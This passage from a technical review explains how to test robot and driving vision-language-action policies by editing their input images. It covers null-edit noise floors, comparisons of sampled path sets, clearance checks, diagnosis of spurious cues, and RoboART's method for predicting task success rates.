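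| 2 | (0.3, 0.3) | (1.0, 0) | 0.76 |
| 3 | (−0.2, 0.4) | (1.5, 0) | 1.75 |
| 4 | (−1.0, 0.4) | (2.5, 0) | 3.52 |

The four distances add up to 6.13 metres, so the average displacement is 1.53 metres. The final displacement is 3.52 metres.

The average and final displacement are both worth reporting. If an edit makes the robot swerve round something and then return to its old line, the average displacement will show the swerve, but the final displacement will be close to zero.

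The two paths must also give positions for the same moments, as *FlowATC* (2026) notes for aircraft trajectories. Otherwise the tester would be comparing the robot's position after two seconds on one path with its position after three on the other. Displacement grows with how far ahead the model predicts. A change in speed of 0.5 metres per second moves the predicted position by half a metre after one second and by three metres after six, so the tester can't simply reuse a tolerance chosen for one model on another that predicts further ahead.

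### Movement that the edit did not cause

Many policies use random numbers to produce an action, so they can predict two different paths from the same image. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. The tester's first control is to run the original image twice with the same seed, which should give identical paths. If the paths differ, something outside the tester's control is varying, as happens with models that run on someone else's server. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), researchers sent a hosted language model the same request 50 times with a fixed seed, and the first three replies were three different programs.

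Running a policy on the same scene with different seeds shows how much its behavior varies without any edit, and the variation can be large. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) reports a test of one robot policy on 24 simulated tasks, with 30 scenes per task and 16 seeds per scene. The policy succeeded on the first run in 64.3% of scenes, and on at least one of the 16 runs in 77.4%. In about 13% of scenes, the first run failed but a run with a different seed succeeded, so a tester who had edited the image between those two runs might have wrongly attributed the success to the edit.

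A common remedy is to use the same seed for the original and the edited image, so that both runs start from the same random noise. Yang and colleagues did this for one of their six driving policies. It removes much of the variation, but it also makes the same-seed control useless as a noise floor. Two identical runs differ by zero, and almost any edit will exceed that, since changing a few pixels may move the path by a millimetre. One seed may also be unrepresentative. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that the choice of a fixed seed affected the measured success rate. The tester should therefore repeat each pair of runs with several seeds and take the noise floor from null edits made under the same conditions.

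*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a careful null edit, though the model it tested answered questions about pictures and did not control a robot. The researchers had an image editor make two versions of each of 500 pictures, one with an object removed and one with an instruction to preserve the content (the null edit). They measured how far each edit shifted the model's probabilities for the possible answers, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). Removing an object shifted the probabilities by 0.061 more than the null edit did (95% confidence interval 0.042 to 0.081). Comparing the two edits on the same picture is a good idea for robot tests too, because some scenes are harder to redraw than others.

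Null edits are necessary even with many runs, because displacement is never negative. Random shifts to the left and right don't cancel out, so the average displacement between noisy runs stays above zero. The tester therefore has to compare a response with the noise floor rather than with zero.

In the invented example, the null edit moves the path by an average of 0.08 metres. Erasing the barrier moves it by 1.53 metres, about 19 times as far. Suppose the tester then draws a toolbox in a side bay, well off the robot's path, and the average displacement is 0.60 metres. The tester wrote down beforehand that this edit should cause no change. The model fails this must-not-change test because 0.60 metres is more than seven times the noise floor.

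With real data, the tester has to turn many null edits into one tolerance. The value that 95% of null edits stay below is a reasonable choice, but about one harmless edit in twenty will then exceed it by chance. On a sheet with forty must-not-change edits, a perfectly good model can be expected to fail a couple. Rerunning borderline cases with new seeds helps separate real failures from chance ones. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) reports a net effect of −7.00 percentage points on the robot-arm policy π0.5 when several disturbances were combined, with a confidence interval that just excluded zero. An independent repetition gave −3.00 points. The study's larger effects persisted when repeated.

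Closed-loop tests need the same control. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA's VLA driving model, which writes a short reason before it plans a path. They placed a stationary car in the lane in 24 reconstructed street scenes, and the share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five. Replaying the unedited scenes produced no comparable change, so random variation doesn't explain the rise.

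### Policies with several good actions

Random variation is harder to deal with when the policy can choose between two quite different actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, explains that many current policies build actions from random noise, so different noise can lead to different strategies. They are designed this way because a model that outputs only one path may average several good paths into a bad one. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) gives an example from a junction, where a single-path model predicted a path roughly between going straight and turning right.

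In another invented example, a box stands in the middle of a passage. The policy passes it on the left in half of its runs and on the right in the other half, ending 0.6 metres from the centre line on that side. Two runs on the unedited image with different seeds will end at the same point half the time and 1.2 metres apart the other half, so their mean final displacement is 0.6 metres.

The tester then erases the box, and every run ends on the centre line. Each new end point is 0.6 metres from either of the old ones, so the mean final displacement is again 0.6 metres. The response equals the variation between unedited runs, so a tester who compared single runs would conclude that the edit had no effect, although it changed every path.

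Averaging the paths first makes this case worse. The average of the left and right paths runs down the centre, through the box, both before and after the edit, so the displacement between the averages is zero. *What Do They See?* uses average paths because they vary less from seed to seed than single paths. Averages work well when all the runs do roughly the same thing. The paper also warns against using the closest of several sampled paths, a common way to score predictions against a real drive. With enough samples, one will probably land near the original path by luck, and the edit will seem to have had no effect.

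What the tester needs is a comparison between the whole set of paths before the edit and the whole set after it. One standard statistic, the energy distance, uses only displacements:

E = 2 × (mean displacement between a "before" run and an "after" run) − (mean displacement between two "before" runs) − (mean displacement between two "after" runs)

For the erased box, this gives 2 × 0.6 − 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 metres. For an edit that doesn't change the policy's behaviour, it gives 2 × 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Because the formula subtracts the variation within each set, it detects the change that the other two methods missed. *EVE* (2025) uses a related measure, maximum mean discrepancy, to compare the actions a robot policy planned at one moment with those it planned slightly later for the same stretch of time. The scores separated failed runs from successful ones.

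With only a few runs per image, the energy distance will rarely be exactly zero, even if the edit has no effect on the predicted paths. To check whether chance could explain the distance, the tester can pool the paths from both images, randomly split them into two groups many times, and calculate the distance for each split. If hardly any of the random splits give a distance as large as the original one, chance is a poor explanation.

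This is still necessary when the two images share seeds. A tiny edit may switch one seed's action from left to right and another's from right to left. Matched runs would then be 1.2 metres apart even though the policy still chooses each side half the time, and a must-not-change test based on matched runs would wrongly record a fault.

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, compared sets of paths in a simpler way. They tested models that predict six possible paths for a self-driving car, and drew the sets predicted before and after an edit on a grid of half-metre squares. Their score is the number of squares that both sets touch divided by the number that either set touches, so 1 means the sets touch the same squares and 0 means they share none. The score is easy to understand, but it leaves out probability and speed. If an edit reduced the chance of passing on the left from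 90% to 10% without changing the paths, the score would still be 1.

The tester should first check that the policy varies between strategies. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026), researchers trained policies to rotate a T-shaped object, which a robot can do equally well by pushing it clockwise or anticlockwise. The training data contained equal numbers of both. Each of the ten trained policies still pushed almost entirely in one direction, which differed between policies. Average paths would have been adequate for such a policy.

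### Blanking the cameras

The noise floor is the smallest response worth noticing. To judge what counts as a large response, the tester can replace every camera image with a blank and measure how far the path moves. Suppose blanking the images moves the path in the barrier example by an average of 2.0 metres. Erasing the barrier then scores 1.53 / 2.0 = 0.77, so it had about three quarters of the effect of losing the camera. The toolbox scores 0.30.

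In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues used this scale to compare four driving VLA models that write out their reasoning before planning a path. In one experiment, they kept the images unchanged and rewrote the decision in the reasoning, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right". As a null edit, they paraphrased the reasoning without changing its meaning, and they subtracted the displacement this caused. They ran every comparison with three seeds and matched each edited run to an unedited one with the same seed.

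| Model and dataset | Cameras blanked, average (m) | Cameras blanked, final (m) | Decision rewritten, average beyond paraphrase (m) | Share of blanking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 2.37 | 5.78 | 0.20 | 8% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 2.41 | 4.92 | −0.02 | −1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 2.58 | 6.08 | 0.26 | 10% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 3.24 | 9.44 | 0.48 | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 3.28 | 9.26 | 0.64 | 19% |

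The negative value for ORION means a new decision moved its path slightly less than a paraphrase did. Without the paraphrase control, any movement could have looked like a response to the new decision. For AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the reasoning or replacing it with filler generally had a larger effect than changing its meaning.

An edit can score above 1 on the blanking scale, because blanking the cameras doesn't always move the path the furthest. A policy that sees only black may predict a stop, which is closer to a U-turn than driving on is. The scale is also misleading if the policy hardly uses its cameras. If blanking moves the path by 0.20 metres and erasing the barrier moves it by 0.15 metres, the score is 0.75, almost the same as in the barrier example, even though the barrier has practically no influence on the plan. The tester should therefore always report the displacement in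 metres next to the ratio.

This second weakness is a concern for at least one model in the table. Cercola and colleagues ran Alpamayo-1.5 on 120 recorded clips, first with blank cameras and then with the images restored but the car's recent motion removed. Removing the motion history shifted the plan along the road roughly ten times as far as blanking the cameras did. They found about the same ratio on 120 clips of unusual events such as roadworks. The gap mostly disappeared for sideways movement. So a response that looks large compared with the effect of blanking the cameras may still be a small part of what determines the car's speed. A tester interested in braking should also remove the motion history to get a second scale.

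Blanking the images also leaves the policy with some information. In a simulated robot-arm task in *Vision-TL-Action* (2026), the success rate fell from 65.62% with two camera views to 23.44% with blank images. The measure allowed the policy 1,024 sampled trajectories per task, so some of the success with blank images may be luck, and some may come from the policy's other inputs.

### Removing the objects a model names

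In the image test, Manalu and colleagues removed the object named in each model's reasoning, then compared the new reasoning and path with the originals.

For three of the four models, they used 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV, a set of real driving recordings. Most scenes in the other dataset, DriveLM, lacked a single removable object that a model would name as the reason for its action.

Five annotators rated 100 clips produced by three candidate editing tools. They scored each clip out of five for realism, how well the tool removed the object, whether it also removed the object's shadows and reflections, and whether it left the rest of the scene intact. DiffuEraser, which fills in whole videos, averaged 3.40, and RORem, which works on single images, averaged 3.65. ObjectClear averaged 4.61 and scored highest on all four criteria. Its lead was widest on shadows and reflections, where it scored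 4.67 and the others scored 3.21 and 3.44.

The team excluded a scene if the model's reasoning did not point to a single removable object or if the object's outline failed a manual check. After editing, they also excluded scenes where the object was still visible, something left in the picture revealed it, or the background had an obvious flaw. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The team doesn't report how many scenes each rule removed. The objects come from each model's own reasoning, so the three sets differ and comparisons between the models are only approximate.

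After the removal, the reasoning never treated the object as still present. The planned paths responded less consistently. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck removed, its reasoning changed to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its planned path stayed about the same.

The team doesn't say how many such cases it found, so it is unclear how common they are. The method section defines the displacement for edited images and says that the team reports it relative to blanking, but the paper contains no table of these displacements. The result therefore supports only the conclusion that a model can update its explanation correctly after an edit and still not follow it. A tester who reads only the new reasoning could pass a model whose path never moved. The method also can't reveal an object that affects the path without appearing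 in the reasoning.

Manalu and colleagues also checked the unedited scenes in which the reasoning said left or right, to see whether the predicted path ended on that side. The path matched the reasoning in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about what chance would give. For AutoVLA, it matched in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on the recordings used for the Alpamayo models.

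The models' results may differ partly because the models were describing different kinds of manoeuvre. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths ended a median of 7.06 metres apart, so many of them were probably turns at junctions. AutoVLA had also received driving instructions, which could have determined both the words and the path. The Alpamayo examples in the paper are small sideways nudges. A car that nudges left around an obstacle on a right-hand bend may still end up to the right of where it started, and this check would count that as a contradiction. This could explain some of Alpamayo-1.5's 84 mismatches, but probably not most of them.

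### Direction and clearance

Displacement measures the size of a change but not whether the change was right. In the barrier example, suppose the model instead predicts (0.3, 0), (−0.4, 0.6), (−1.9, 0.8) and (−4.5, 0.8) after the barrier disappears. Each position is as far from the original as before, so the average displacement is still 1.53 metres and the final displacement is still 3.52 metres, even though the model now predicts that the robot will retreat 4.5 metres from an open passage.

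The test sheet catches this because it specifies a direction, requiring the last position to move at least 2 metres further forward. The first version moves it 3.5 metres forward and passes, while the second moves it 3.5 metres back and fails. For vehicles on curved roads, *Physically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2021) splits the distance between two paths into a part along the road and a part across it. A tester could use the same split to see whether an edit changed the car's speed or its steering.

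In real tests, movement in the wrong direction is common. When Yang and colleagues erased pedestrians from street scenes, the plan clearly moved in 121 cases. With the pedestrian visible, the plan kept farther away in 43 of these cases and came closer in 42. One policy, DiffusionDrive, reacted in few scenes but mostly in the right direction, with a median increase in distance of 2.16 metres. SimLingo reacted in more scenes than the other five policies combined, but moved towards the pedestrian in 32 of them and away in 13. A ranking by displacement would have put SimLingo first. Its developers trained it in simulation, so the use of real photographs may have contributed to these errors.

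*What Do They See?* reports how far Alpamayo 1's predicted path moved when single objects were removed from 210 street scenes. The average was 0.66 metres for buses, 0.48 for traffic lights, 0.46 for people and 0.35 for cars. A minority of large displacements raises these averages. Removing a car moved the path by less than 0.40 metres in three quarters of cases, but by 7.78 metres in one. Among the quarter of objects with the largest displacements, the size of the displacement had almost no correlation (0.03) with whether the prediction got closer to the human driver's path. The paper reports no null edit, and only 39.7% of the objects ranked among the three most influential in their scene stayed in the top three across three seeds, so the figures for whole classes are more trustworthy than those for any one object.

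Signed measures can hide changes, because gains and losses cancel when a tester averages them over many scenes. Roelofs and colleagues deleted from recorded traffic all the road users that human labellers had judged irrelevant to the car. For one model, the error against the real drive fell in many scenes and rose in others, with a mean absolute change of 0.141 metres. The mean error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, about a seventh as much. These models take lists of positions as input, not images, so inpainting flaws could not have caused the shifts.

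A large response in the right direction may still not be enough. In another test by Cercola and colleagues, the car ahead stopped in 24 simulated scenes where only braking could prevent a collision. Alpamayo-1.5 slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with runs in which the other car drove on, but it still hit the stopped car in 13 of the 24 scenes. An edited-input check that tested only whether the model slowed down would have passed it.

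For this reason the tester should also calculate clearance, which is the smallest gap between the robot and the obstacle along the predicted path. If the robot and the obstacle are roughly round, with radii r and s, and the obstacle is at position oₜ at time t,

clearance = minimum over t of ‖pₜ − oₜ‖ − r − s

Yang and colleagues allow 1.0 metre for half the width of the car and 0.4 metres for the pedestrian. A plan that brings the car's centre to within 1.9 metres of the pedestrian's centre leaves a clearance of 0.5 metres. A negative clearance means contact. For a long vehicle, the outline of the whole body is more accurate than a circle. Cercola and colleagues use this outline to report the share of sampled paths that overlap the obstacle. That share also suits policies with several good actions, because it counts each sampled path instead of averaging them.

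A policy can score well on clearance by hardly moving. When Cercola and colleagues gave VaVAM, a video-based driving model, the same frame over and over, its planned paths became too short to reach any obstacles, so the overlap with them fell to zero. With normal video, the model also scored better on overlap than Alpamayo-1.5, partly because it moved sideways, but it left the road in most closed-loop runs. For the robot in the passage, the tester would therefore check clearance from the walls as well as the obstacle, and require forward progress wherever the way is open.

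## Diagnosing a model that ignores the obstacle or reacts to the wrong thing

A model can fail the test sheet in two ways. Its prediction may stay the same after an edit that should change it. For example, the operator erases the barrier and the model still predicts a U-turn. Or it may change after an edit that shouldn't matter, as when adding a toolbox to a side bay bends the predicted path. One fault can cause both failures. A model that learned to turn at the yellow floor marking will still predict a U-turn when only the barrier is erased, and will predict a path through the barrier when only the marking is erased.

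The right remedy depends on the cause, and more demonstrations of the same kind may only strengthen a bad habit.

### Cues that accompany the action

A cue can predict the demonstrator's action without causing it. In an example from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other sees the same image with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for several frames, so the light reliably predicts whether the driver will be braking in the next one. The network that sees the light learns to brake when it is on, while the other has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

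Both networks fit the recordings well, but only the one that doesn't see the dashboard drives well. On the road, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so a network that brakes only when the light is on may never brake. As with the yellow marking, the tester can't find this fault with held-out recordings but can find it by editing the input. The tester switches the light on in an image of an empty road, or off in an image with a pedestrian, and compares the network's outputs before and after the edit.

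To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues built the same problem into simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, they printed the player's previous action on the screen as a number. The network trained with this number predicted an expert's held-out moves better than one trained on the ordinary screen, but it played worse.

A robot's own motion can act like the brake light, because a robot that is turning now will usually still be turning a moment later. A model that relies on this motion may continue a U-turn after the barrier has gone, and may fail to begin one when a barrier appears.

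de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier driving study in a realistic video game that fit this explanation. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove only about half as far (144.92 against 268.95) and had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The collision counts varied widely, with a spread of 5.72 for the network that received past positions, so that difference alone would be weak evidence. It also needed more interventions, 2.94 against 1.30.

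A tester who edits only the camera images could miss that a model relies mainly on its text inputs. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* cites a study in which driving models could still plan well without camera images but did worse without their text inputs.

### Memorised trajectories

A policy may also repeat a movement from training while largely ignoring where objects are now. This is hard to notice in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks that many researchers use to compare VLA models. Its test scenes repeat the training scenes with only tiny shifts in the objects' positions, so an arm that repeats a learned movement can still succeed.

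*LIBERO-PRO* moves the objects further. OpenVLA and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, failed almost every time once the object was more than about 0.2 units from its usual place in the simulator. π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units. In one group of tasks, it succeeded in 38% of runs with moved objects, and the other two models never succeeded.

Another test replaced the bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, and the arm picked up the soup. This is weaker evidence of memorisation, because no movement is correct when the requested object is missing, and the demonstrations never showed the arm how to refuse. It is also a single example. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a rate for a similar swap, in which a red block replaced a red apple. π0.5 correctly rejected the block in 85% of trials, but did worse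 in cluttered scenes.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for three of the models. The layout changes add objects, move the target, or both.

| Model | Original scenes | Layout changed | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 31.6% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 77.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
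| π0 | 94.2% | 70.4% | 15.8% | 6.6% |

We would expect the result in the last column if the arm repeats a memorised sequence of movements, because the same movements from a different starting pose end in a different place. But the unfamiliar pose also changes the images and joint readings, so the result doesn't prove memorisation.

When Fei and colleagues tested the two layout changes separately, extra objects reduced success only slightly for five of the ten models, while moving the target reduced it much more. Valle and colleagues had found that an extra object often changed the arm's path. These results can both be true because an arm can take a different path and still finish the task.

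Newer models do better on this benchmark. The best of the models that Fei and colleagues first compared scored 69.6% overall, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%. It also says that its method alone does not solve viewpoint changes or large rearrangements of objects. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another model's success rate fell from 96.75% on the standard tasks to 80.03% on the altered ones, and warns that the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

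### Ignored objects and failed grasps

An arm that goes to the wrong place needs a different remedy from one that reaches the right object and drops it, but both count as a failed task. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* separates the two by recording where the gripper first closes. It swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, then ran six VLA models on five tasks. Five models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had stood in training. π0.5 usually did the same, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs.

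When the scene stayed the same but the instruction named a different object in it, OpenVLA-OFT and two other models still went to the place they had learned for the scene's original task, so the scene determined their movement. π0 and a variant of it went to the place where the newly requested object had stood in training, and π0.5 usually did too. These models used the instruction to select a remembered place instead of the object in the image.

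On a wider set of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 reached the right object in 22.0% of runs and completed the task in 16.6%. Assuming every success began with such a reach, only 5.4% of runs failed after reaching the right object, so poor grasping explains few of the failures. After the correction described earlier, it reached the right object in 52.6% of runs and completed the task in 40.8%, so on the same assumption 11.8% of runs failed after a correct reach.

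Other recent tests record the type of failure. In *Spa-Bench* (2026), evaluators watching real robots note whether the policy chose the wrong object or failed to hold the right one. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) uses an AI model to make a similar judgement from images of each run. In *APT* (2026), π0.5 failed all 20 trials that required a series of tasks. It misidentified the task in 12 and linked the instruction to the scene incorrectly in the other 8, so none of the failures was purely physical. For the inspection robot, the equivalent distinction is between a path that goes straight through the barrier and one that turns too late.

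### Removing objects one at a time

Li and colleagues' 2020 test is an early way to find which object a driving model depends on by removing objects from its input. They compared it with methods that use the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the network draws on each part of its input. For parked vehicles, removing objects located the one responsible with 39.8% accuracy, against 20.1% for a network with attention weights on each object. In congestion, the figures were 81.0% and 8.9%. The closest competitor combined attention with removal and scored 34.6% for parked vehicles and 62.7% in congestion. Li and colleagues built the competing methods themselves, so the exact margins are uncertain.

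The procedure always selects one object, even if none had much effect. A tester should first check that the largest response exceeds the noise floor.

Scoring pedestrians one at a time can mislead when they cross in a group. If three people are crossing, the car should stop even when one of them is removed, so each person's score should be low. Li and colleagues found high scores for all of them and suspected that their masking method also affected how the network processed the people nearby. When they inpainted each person instead, the scores fell. The lower scores make more sense, but a tester who looked only at them might conclude that no pedestrian mattered. Removing all three together would show that the group affects the car's decision to stop.

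*DROID* extended this work in 2021 with a new model of how drivers make decisions. The 2026 tests on driving VLA models use photorealistic removal and measure a whole predicted path, whereas the original work had only "Go" and "Stop".

*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) applies the idea while the robot is working. Its system, BYOVLA ("Bring Your Own VLA"), uses a vision-language model to list the things in the camera image that don't matter for the task. It then blurs each listed object in turn, reruns the policy and measures how far the predicted gripper movement shifts. If the average shift is at least 2 millimetres, BYOVLA inpaints the object before passing the image to the policy. For backgrounds, it tests with noise instead of blur and changes the colour if the average shift is at least 1 millimetre.

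In a test on a real arm, the policy Octo had to put a carrot on a plate. It succeeded in 67% of trials in a plain scene, and adding five irrelevant objects cut its success rate by 40%. BYOVLA restored the original rate. Erasing every irrelevant object did not, probably because Octo was trained on scenes with such objects, and the emptied, inpainted image was unlike them. In one case, the robot succeeded after BYOVLA erased a towel, an orange and a donut, but failed when a knife and a cup were erased too.

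With OpenVLA and a different task, both versions raised success by 20–25%, so selective erasing had an advantage with only one of the two policies. Each condition in that test had 15 trials, so three extra successes would account for a 20-point gain.

The threshold is also open to question, because Octo's actions vary between runs even without any blur. Hancock and colleagues first set it at the upper quartile of the shifts they measured in 60 recorded scenes, about 5 millimetres, then lowered it to 2 millimetres after a few trials on their own robot. A threshold based on null edits would separate the effect of an object from the random variation between runs.

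BYOVLA's list of sensitive regions is useful before deployment because it shows the tester which irrelevant things affect the policy. Using BYOVLA as a permanent fix is riskier, especially on a mobile robot, because the system could erase a real obstacle from the policy's view if the vision-language model wrongly lists it as irrelevant. The experiments avoided this risk by using objects that did not affect the path the arm had to take.

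### Why one correct response is not enough

In the earlier example, every barrier in the demonstrations stood on a yellow marking. Suppose the operator erases both, and the model changes from a U-turn to driving on. Models with four different habits would pass this test:

| Image | Turns for the barrier | Turns for the marking | Turns for either | Turns only for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier and marking | U-turn | U-turn | U-turn | U-turn |
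| Barrier only | U-turn | Drives on | U-turn | Drives on |
| Marking only | Drives on | U-turn | U-turn | Drives on |
| Neither | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |

The test uses only the top and bottom rows, where all four models agree. An image with only the barrier reveals the two models that would drive into it, and an image with only the marking reveals the two that would turn back for no reason. The tester needs both images because a model that still turns after the barrier is removed may respond only to the marking or to either cue, and only the first kind of model would drive into a barrier on bare floor.

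In LIBERO, the requested object and its usual place are two such cues. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* examined how π0.5 uses them by blocking connections inside the network. The instruction can affect the arm's movement directly, or through the image by helping the network locate the named object. When objects were moved and reaches were counted more strictly, the unmodified model reached the object in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So the model used the object's position, but the direct route often sent the arm to the familiar place instead. In the original scenes, both routes led to the same spot, so blocking the direct route still left 199 correct reaches out of 200.

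### A diagnostic sequence

The easiest explanation to check is a faulty edit. The tester repeats the edit with several seeds and makes a null edit of the same size nearby by repainting an empty patch. If editing a toolbox in a side bay moves the path by 0.60 metres and the null edit moves it by 0.55, the toolbox probably isn't the cause. If the model didn't respond when a barrier was erased, the tester checks that the barrier's shadow is gone and that no second camera view still shows the barrier.

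Next, the tester removes other cues one at a time, restoring each before removing the next. For the erased barrier, these might be the marking, a warning sign and a cone. If no single removal changes the prediction, the tester removes them in pairs, since either of two cues may be enough to produce it. For the toolbox, the tester learns more by changing one property at a time. If the path bends when the toolbox is green but not when it is grey, the model may be responding to the colour of the barriers it saw in training.

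The tester then replaces the motion history with zeros. Because a velocity of zero means the robot is standing still, the zeros can themselves affect the model's output. A second run with the history of a robot driving steadily forward helps to separate this effect from that of removing the recorded turn. If the U-turn disappears only in the second run, the recorded turn was probably sustaining it.

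Finally, the tester varies the obstacle's position in steps, such as 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 metres ahead. A model that responds to the obstacle should turn later each time. If the predicted turn stays 1.6 metres ahead throughout, the model is probably repeating a learned path.

| Result | Cause it supports | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The null edit moves the path about as far as the real edit | A flaw in the edit, or random variation | Improve the edit and repeat the test before retraining |
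| The response depends on another object, a marking or a colour | A cue that accompanied the action in training | Demonstrations or edited training images that show each cue without the other |
| The U-turn ends when the history shows steady driving | Reliance on past motion | Demonstrations that meet obstacles at varied speeds and turning rates, and a comparison model trained without the history |
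| The turn stays in one place as the barrier moves | A memorised trajectory | Demonstrations with barriers in many places |
| The response is right only for some positions | Training that covered too small a range | Demonstrations outside that range, or a narrower operating area |

Several causes can be present at once, so the tester should complete the sequence even if an early step finds one.

When the tester doesn't know which inputs to withhold, de Haan and colleagues offer a systematic way to choose. They train one network while hiding random subsets of its inputs and telling it which ones are hidden, so it can act on any subset. Three possible cues give 2³ = 8 subsets, each producing a different version of the policy. To find the best subset, they either run the versions and score them, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the versions disagree most. Some versions will drive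 badly, so it is safer to run them in a simulator.

Retraining on new demonstrations helps more with some changes than with others. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. Its success rate on the altered tasks rose from 67.9% to 79.5% overall, and from 55.6% to 92.8% with moved cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a different starting pose. The same software generated the training and test scenes, so the gains may not extend to other kinds of change. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) collected demonstrations only in the conditions they predicted would be worst, and success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold.

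Edited training images are easier to produce, but they can teach the model a false cue. If every image with an inpainted patch is labeled "drive on", the model may learn to drive on whenever it detects inpainting. The training set should therefore include null edits of scenes where the right action is still to turn back.

A narrower operating area works only if someone can enforce it. A site manager can keep the robot out of passages unlike those in the demonstrations, or require crews to use one type of barrier. Nobody can control where a pipe will fall, so a model that mishandles fallen pipes needs retraining. After retraining, the tester should use new recordings and new edits, because a model trained on the old ones may have memorised the correct responses to them.

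## Predicting success rates from edited images

The checks described so far look at one predicted action at a time. They can reveal that a policy mishandles a grey barrier, but they don't predict how often the robot will complete its task after a site changes its lighting or flooring. Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system called RoboART (Robotics Automated Red Teaming) that estimates this success rate from edited images. They then tested the estimates in more than 500 trials on a real robot arm.

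### How RoboART makes a prediction

The tester first lists the changes to examine, which the paper calls factors, such as red lighting or a laptop on the table. For each factor, an image generator follows a written instruction to edit pictures from the start of recorded episodes, producing four versions of each. A vision-language model compares these with the original and picks the best, or discards the picture if none matches the instruction. Given the full editing instruction, this model rejected many acceptable edits, so Majumdar and colleagues gave it a shortened one.

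RoboART then measures how unfamiliar each edited image is to the policy. Inside the network, the camera images, the joint readings and the operator's choice of object become a long list of numbers called an embedding, and the policy computes its action from that list. If e is the embedding of the edited image and eᵢ is the embedding of an image from training, the distance between them is

1 − (e · eᵢ) / (‖e‖ ‖eᵢ‖)

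This cosine distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. An image's score is its average distance from the k most similar training images, where k is 5 for one policy and 10 for the other.

The next step is to decide how high a score has to be before the image counts as unfamiliar. RoboART uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from examples held out of training. The tester scores n ordinary, unedited images of this kind and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. If the policy's success rate in ordinary conditions is R, the threshold is the score at position

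⌈(n + 1) × R⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 images and a success rate of 0.65, the position is 101 × 0.65 = 65.65, rounded up to 66. The 66th smallest score becomes the threshold, which leaves 34 of the 100 ordinary images above it, close to the policy's 35% failure rate.

The predicted success rate for a factor is 1 minus the share of its edited images that exceed the threshold. If 40 of 100 images edited to show red lighting exceed it, the predicted success rate is 0.60.

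Conformal prediction guarantees that a new image from ordinary conditions has at most a 35% chance of exceeding the threshold. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which sets similar thresholds for a two-armed robot, warns that such guarantees don't strictly hold once the surroundings, the operator's behaviour or the hardware changes. RoboART's edits change the surroundings on purpose, so the guarantee doesn't cover its predictions.

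Those predictions depend on the hypothesis that the share of images flagged as unfamiliar will match the share of failed trials. The two shares match in ordinary conditions because the tester chose the detector's threshold to make them equal, but the flagged scenes need not be the ones where the robot fails. For example, the arm might fail on the 35% of scenes with slippery cans while the detector flags a different 35% with crowded tables.

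### Checking the predictions on a real robot

Majumdar and colleagues trained two policies to grasp blocks, soft toys, small cans and artificial fruit from a table covered with a pink mat. They trained both on more than 3,000 demonstrations produced by motion-planning software, all with the same mat and lighting. One was a diffusion policy that output a short sequence of joint movements. The other was a hybrid that could also choose a single point in space and have a motion planner move the arm there. Each succeeded in about 65% of 30 trials in ordinary conditions.

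The team tested twelve factors: three colours of light, three colours of mat, two trash cans, a laptop, a candle, a person standing close to the table, and a change in the table's height. RoboART scored 100 edited images for each factor, and each policy then made at least 20 real attempts under each factor. The team also tested the same detector on the real images from the start of those attempts.

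| Policy | Images scored per factor | Rank correlation | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
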